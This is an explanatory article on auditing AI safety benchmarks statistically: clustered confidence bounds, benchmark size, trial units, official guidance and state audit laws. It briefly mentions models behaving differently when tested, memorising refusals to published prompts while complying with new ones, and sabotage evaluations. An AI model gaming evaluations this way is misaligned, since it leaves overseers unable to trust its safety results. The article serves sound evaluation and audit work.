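With 200 held-out digits, the test would almost always detect a set in which half the digits had stayed upright, but would usually miss one in which a tenth had. These figures assume that the classifier reaches the highest accuracy the bias allows, which is optimistic for a small training set. Lawrence and colleagues found that accuracy stayed well above 50% with much smaller samples of MNIST and QM9, but both datasets have a very strong bias. A more realistic check would be to plant a weak bias in many samples of the size under audit, retrain the classifier on each, and count how often the test detects the bias. This proposal combines their method with an ordinary power simulation.

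Planting can also show that two tests deserve different levels of trust even when both find nothing. Chiu and colleagues ran their shuffling check on simulated particle decays as well. Before the shuffling, all their tests rejected the expected relationship in less than 1% of samples. Afterwards, the tests designed for the group of transformations rejected it 65% to 78% of the time, but ordinary permutation tests did so only 20% to 28% of the time. So the permutation tests would usually have found nothing even if the relationship had been absent.

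The planted regularity has to resemble the one the auditor fears. Shuffling destroys a relationship completely, so detecting it doesn't show how well the test would detect a partial failure. The kind of pattern matters as much as its strength. With the two interleaved spirals, an auditor who planted only the version with every point on one level would have judged the test fully sensitive, although it missed the other version.

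## How could an auditor of safety benchmarks use these tests?

An auditor can combine the methods from the earlier sections into one procedure:

1. Write down the claim that readers will draw from the score, and the randomness it assumes.
2. List the template, source and author of every item. Where there are no records, look for groups in the wording, the file order and earlier models' results.
3. Choose the groupings, tests and tolerances.
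4. Run the tests, and plant a known regularity to check that they can detect one.
5. Recompute the confidence interval using the groups from step 2.
6. Restate the claim so that it covers only what the data support.

This sequence is a proposal. Each step has a published basis, but there seems to be no published trial of the whole sequence on a safety benchmark. The official guidance and audit laws described below set broader standards, and none appears to require these particular tests.

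The first three steps come before any results because an auditor who already knows the score can easily choose a convenient grouping. For example, grouping the prompts by subject might leave the interval narrow when grouping them by template would double its width. Planning the analysis in advance is called preregistration. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes it as best practice. Under this guidance, evaluators also draft and approve the results report before they start work with the model.

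### Matching the tests to the claim

Suppose a developer gives a model 520 harmful requests, gets no harmful responses and announces that the model is safe against such requests. Readers could interpret this claim in several ways, and each interpretation needs a different check.

| What readers may conclude | What that assumes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely complies with requests of this kind | The requests are independent draws from that kind | Group them by template and source, then recompute the interval |
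| It refuses however the request is worded | The published wording is not special | Reword the requests, rerun the model and compare |
| It can tell harmful requests from harmless ones | No surface feature separates the two | Add harmless requests on the same subjects and train a classifier on a few features of wording |
| It behaves the same way in use | The model does not treat the test differently | Compare the prompts with real requests, keeping format and purpose separate |

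The original 520 requests can't support the third conclusion at all, because a model that refused everything would also get a perfect score.

If a claim covers only these 520 requests, shared templates don't matter, and running each request several times is enough to measure the randomness in the model's responses. But a safety claim usually covers other requests too.

The plan should also record a tolerance for each check. For the comparison with real requests, the tolerance could be the highest classifier accuracy the auditor will accept in an equivalence test. The plan should include the number of planned tests too, since any correction for multiple testing depends on it.

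### Is the benchmark large enough?

The auditor can work out in advance how rare a harm the benchmark could detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) does this for eight safety suites, using two measures. One is the power to detect that a new model has half the harm rate of an old one. The other is the false-certification probability, which is the chance that a model with harm rate p gets through n independent prompts without a single harmful response, or (1 − p)ⁿ. These are the results for four of the suites:

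| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | False certification at a harm rate of 1% | False certification at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% | below 0.1% | 12.2% |

The false-certification figures for HarmBench come from applying the formula to its 400 prompts. Of the eight benchmarks, XSTest has the lowest power and SafetyBench has the highest. StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts, has a 73.1% probability of false certification at a harm rate of 0.1%.

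The harm rates are assumptions, and they are the same for every suite. Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite, so the table compares their sizes, not their quality. Two of the suites don't measure harmful responses. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

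Comparing two models' harm rates takes far more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. To detect a fall in harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, each model would have to answer about 3,679 prompts. For a model with a 1% harm rate, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many.

These figures assume independent prompts. Under that assumption, AdvBench easily passes the 5% standard, but it contains near-copies and has at most about 290 distinct requests. If a model always treated near-copies alike, the false-certification probability at a harm rate of 1% would be at least 5.4%, and AdvBench would just miss the standard.

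No existing suite is nearly large enough to detect very rare harms reliably. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 10,000 has a 94.9% chance of giving no harmful responses on AdvBench, and getting that chance below 5% would take 29,956 prompts.

The strictness of the standard should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Kaur shows that a clean result must then shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. That takes 915 independent prompts if "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, and 9,204 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

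### A clean result on 520 prompts

Suppose the developer claims that the harm rate on requests of this kind is below 1%. If all 520 prompts are independent, the 95% upper bound is the harm rate p at which a clean result would have a 5% probability. Solving (1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05 gives 0.57%, so the claim passes.

But the auditor then finds that the prompts come from 52 templates with ten variants each. If the model always treats all ten variants alike, there are only 52 independent results. The equation becomes (1 − p)⁵² = 0.05, and the bound rises to 5.6%.

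The evidence weakens just as sharply when measured by how much it shifts the odds. A clean result is 13.7 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1% with 520 independent prompts, but only 1.3 times as likely with 52.

The true correlation between variants is probably somewhere in between. Kaur advises against dividing 520 by the design effect and using the resulting effective sample size in the same equation, because the exact binomial interval applies to a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually neither whole nor a real count of trials. Another problem is that the design effect describes how clustering changes the variance of a score, while the bound depends on the probability of seeing no harm at all. That probability can differ between two sets of results with the same variance.

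A beta-binomial model represents the clusters directly. Each template has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The average of these rates is p, and the intraclass correlation ρ determines how much they vary. If ρ is near 0, all the templates have nearly the same rate. If it is near 1, nearly every template always fails or never does. With θ = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the probability that all m variants of a template produce harmless responses is the product of

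(θ(1 − p) + j)/(θ + j), for j = 0, 1, …, m − 1.

The auditor raises this product to the power of 52, one factor for each template, and finds the p that makes the result 0.05. This table compares the bounds from the two methods:

| ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from the shortcut | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 273.7 | 1.09% | 0.82% |
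| 0.5 | 94.5 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 57.1 | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The choice of method can change whether a claim passes. The claim that the harm rate is below 1% passes up to a ρ of about 0.17 under the beta-binomial model, but with the shortcut it fails once ρ reaches about 0.08.

The shortcut's bound is too high here, but the beta-binomial model's bound can be too low, because the model assumes a particular distribution of failure rates across templates. If most templates never fail and a few fail about half the time, ρ is still 0.5, but the bound is 2.9% instead of 2.0%.

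A clean run also provides no estimate of ρ, since the results don't differ from one another. The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap both give zero, which would imply that the harm rate is certainly zero. The auditor needs outside information about ρ, such as results from earlier models that sometimes failed. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* found that public results from a few other systems were enough to plan a typical coding evaluation. That study didn't cover harms this rare, and ρ may differ for a model that almost never fails, so it is safer to report the bound for a range of ρ values.

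If there is no usable estimate, the auditor can fall back on 5.6%, which holds for any correlation within templates. Picking one variant at random from each template leaves 52 independent trials with no harmful response, however closely the other variants agree. The templates must still be independent draws from the kind of request the claim covers.

Mistakes in judging the responses would raise all these bounds. For example, if an automatic judge catches only 80% of harmful responses, the auditor should divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.57% to 0.72%.

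The restated claim might read: "The model gave no harmful response to ten variants of each of 52 request templates. If those templates are representative of such requests, the harm rate is below 5.6% with 95% confidence." An auditor with good evidence that ρ is about 0.1 could add that this lowers the bound to 0.82%. Neither bound applies to actual use without a separate argument that the test requests resemble real ones because, as Kaur points out, a model could fail on exactly the requests that the test omits.

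### What counts as one trial?

An auditor can't interpret a harm rate without knowing what the developer counted. In the Claude 2 report, 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a reference refusal, and Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses, but an auditor can estimate a range. If each of the four prompts had at least one harmful response out of five, and the prompt that failed "about half" the time had two or three, then between 5 and 18 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.3% to 1.1%. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would give 0.24%, which is below that range because it divides a count of prompts by a count of responses.

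Simulated conversations raise the same question. Souly and colleagues ran sabotage tests for the UK AI Security Institute in which the model playing the user could return to an earlier point and try a different approach, so one scenario could have several branches. They therefore reported separately whether a behaviour occurred in the last branch, whether it occurred in any branch, and how often it occurred on average across branches.

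When human experts attack a model, each attempt builds on the last, so Kaur counts a campaign of 100 attempts as one trial. A second trial requires a different person who starts again with no information from the first. A single campaign can still be strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It would then be nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. If it would break 85% of acceptable models, it would be only 1.5 times as likely. To estimate the rate for unsafe models, an auditor needs a positive control, meaning a model already known to have the dangerous ability.

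Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for each kind of harm. These are some of the main ones, filled in for the example of 520 prompts with an assumed ρ of 0.1:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | One prompt |
| Number of trials | 520 |
| Harmful responses | 0 |
| Responses per prompt | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.1, from earlier models |
| Effective sample size | 273.7 |
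| Exact upper bound, ignoring clusters | 0.57% |
| Upper bound allowing for clusters | 0.82% |
| Shift in the odds towards 0.5% and away from 1% | Factor of 6.2 |

An auditor should add a field for the number of templates or sources, which the reporting template lacks. A reader can calculate the fallback bound of 5.6% directly from that number, which is 52 here. Without it, the reader would have to work backwards from the effective sample size and assume that every template has the same number of variants.

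Developers already have most of the information for this template but rarely publish it. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the reports described how the trials were related.

### Official guidance

The International Network's guidance comes closest to addressing hidden regularities. It notes that more varied test items reduce the risk that "shared idiosyncrasies" will affect the results. It recommends inspecting items by hand where possible, using power analysis to decide how many to include, and reporting whenever the model comments that it is being tested. It does not set out a formal test for shared templates or answer patterns.

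The guidance is also mainly about capability tests. It excludes tests of how a model is inclined to behave and red-team tests, including automated tests of refusal. It therefore doesn't cover AdvBench or HarmBench, although the same statistical advice would apply to them.

One recommendation is to adjust prompts or settings on one part of the data and report results from another. If variants of one template end up in both parts, the second part contains items similar to those used for the adjustments. An auditor can avoid this by keeping all variants of a template in the same part.

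The Network builds on NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST opened the draft for public comment in January 2026 and describes the practices as voluntary. In a second document, NIST urges evaluators to state which statistical model they use to analyse results and what it assumes, as in step 1 of the procedure above. NIST argues that mixed models can also expose problems in a benchmark's design. When it analysed results from 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it found that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models.

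The UK AI Security Institute provides methods, such as Inspect's clustered standard errors and the comparison of simulated tests with real sessions, but does not set legal requirements. Kaur thinks current programmes, including the institute's, focus more on whether safety holds up under new kinds of attack than on sample size or resemblance to real use. Kaur wants independent evaluators to check all three, so that they judge a test's design as well as its result.

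### The EU code and US audit laws

Europe's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers that sign the code. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. Hidden regularities can undermine it, so the code gives evaluators a reason to look for them.

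An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test their models. One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, which depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. Finding no significant difference between the two models is poor support for that exemption, because at the harm rates in Kaur's example, a test on a benchmark of AdvBench's size would miss a twofold difference more than three quarters of the time. An equivalence test that accounts for clustering would be better evidence.

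The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits from January 2028. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

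The Illinois audit checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on managing and disclosing catastrophic risks. The audit provisions don't mention benchmark statistics or the structure of test sets. But developers must publish how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices, so the guidance from NIST and the Network could become relevant to an audit. The auditor must also describe its methods in its report, which would show readers whether it had examined the benchmarks.

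Other states are considering similar rules. A New York State Senate bill, *S. 10373*, would give outside verifiers access to unredacted documents. A Massachusetts proposal would require annual audits. Two technology trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), object that its audit rules raise "significant practical and implementation concerns".

### Private items and limited budgets

Keeping test items private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but also harder for outsiders to find regularities in them. The Illinois law gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but developers may insist that auditors read the materials on the premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. Auditors would therefore need permission to run their tests on the developer's computers.

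An auditor can run some checks without seeing the text of the items. For example, the auditor can recompute the interval from a table that lists the model's results and a code for each item's template and source. The auditor could then inspect a random sample of items on site to check that the codes are right. This arrangement is a suggestion, not an established practice.

The Network's guidance says that outside evaluators often have tight budgets, but it doesn't say which checks they should prioritize. Recomputing the interval is a sensible start because it needs no new model runs. Text similarity checks and simple classifiers also need few resources. Rewording requests takes more work, since the auditor has to check the new wordings and run the model again.

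To bring the fallback bound below 1%, a developer needs 299 independent templates. A test set with one prompt from each can cost less to run than the example, which has 520 prompts. The main expense is writing the new templates, because software can produce variants of an existing template at almost no cost.

### Training on a published audit

An audit report that describes a benchmark's weaknesses also shows developers what to train on. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies what an evaluator can learn if the developer may have trained on the test. In that setting, an evaluator who sees only the model's outputs on the test items can evaluate the model accurately only if a fairly small number of distinct inputs makes up most of what it will face. For example, a transit company's chatbot may get the same question about monthly passes again and again, so it doesn't matter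 whether the model has memorised the answer.

Harmful requests are unlikely to meet this condition, because attackers can keep changing the wording. A model could memorise refusals for every published prompt and still comply with new ones. Talwar shows that an evaluator who can also try new inputs may do better, depending on the task.

An auditor could therefore publish the type of flaw and its estimated effect but withhold the new items that test for it. Hidden items can still leak, sometimes just through repeated use, so each audit would need some new templates. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with vision-language models.

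Preregistration could also reveal the tests too early. The auditor can avoid this by giving the plan to a third party, who would release it along with the results.

### Keeping old scores comparable

The auditor can leave every item in place, add template labels and recompute the intervals, which corrects the false precision and keeps the results comparable with earlier ones. The old scores stay the same, though some differences between models may no longer be significant.

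Fixing a biased score is harder because it usually means changing the items. If the repair only removes items, as pruning does, anyone with the old item-by-item results can rescore earlier models on the remaining items. The Network recommends keeping full logs, which would make this possible. If the repair adds or rewrites items, the auditor has to run some earlier models on both versions, which is impossible for models that are no longer available.

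Models may keep their rankings after such a change even when their scores shift, as they largely did when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set. Stable rankings can help somewhat in choosing between two models, but they don't help a regulator whose limit is a harm rate of 1%, because a model that met the limit on the old version could exceed it on the new one without having changed. The Network advises a new major version number for any significant change in design, and regulators should specify which version a limit applies to.
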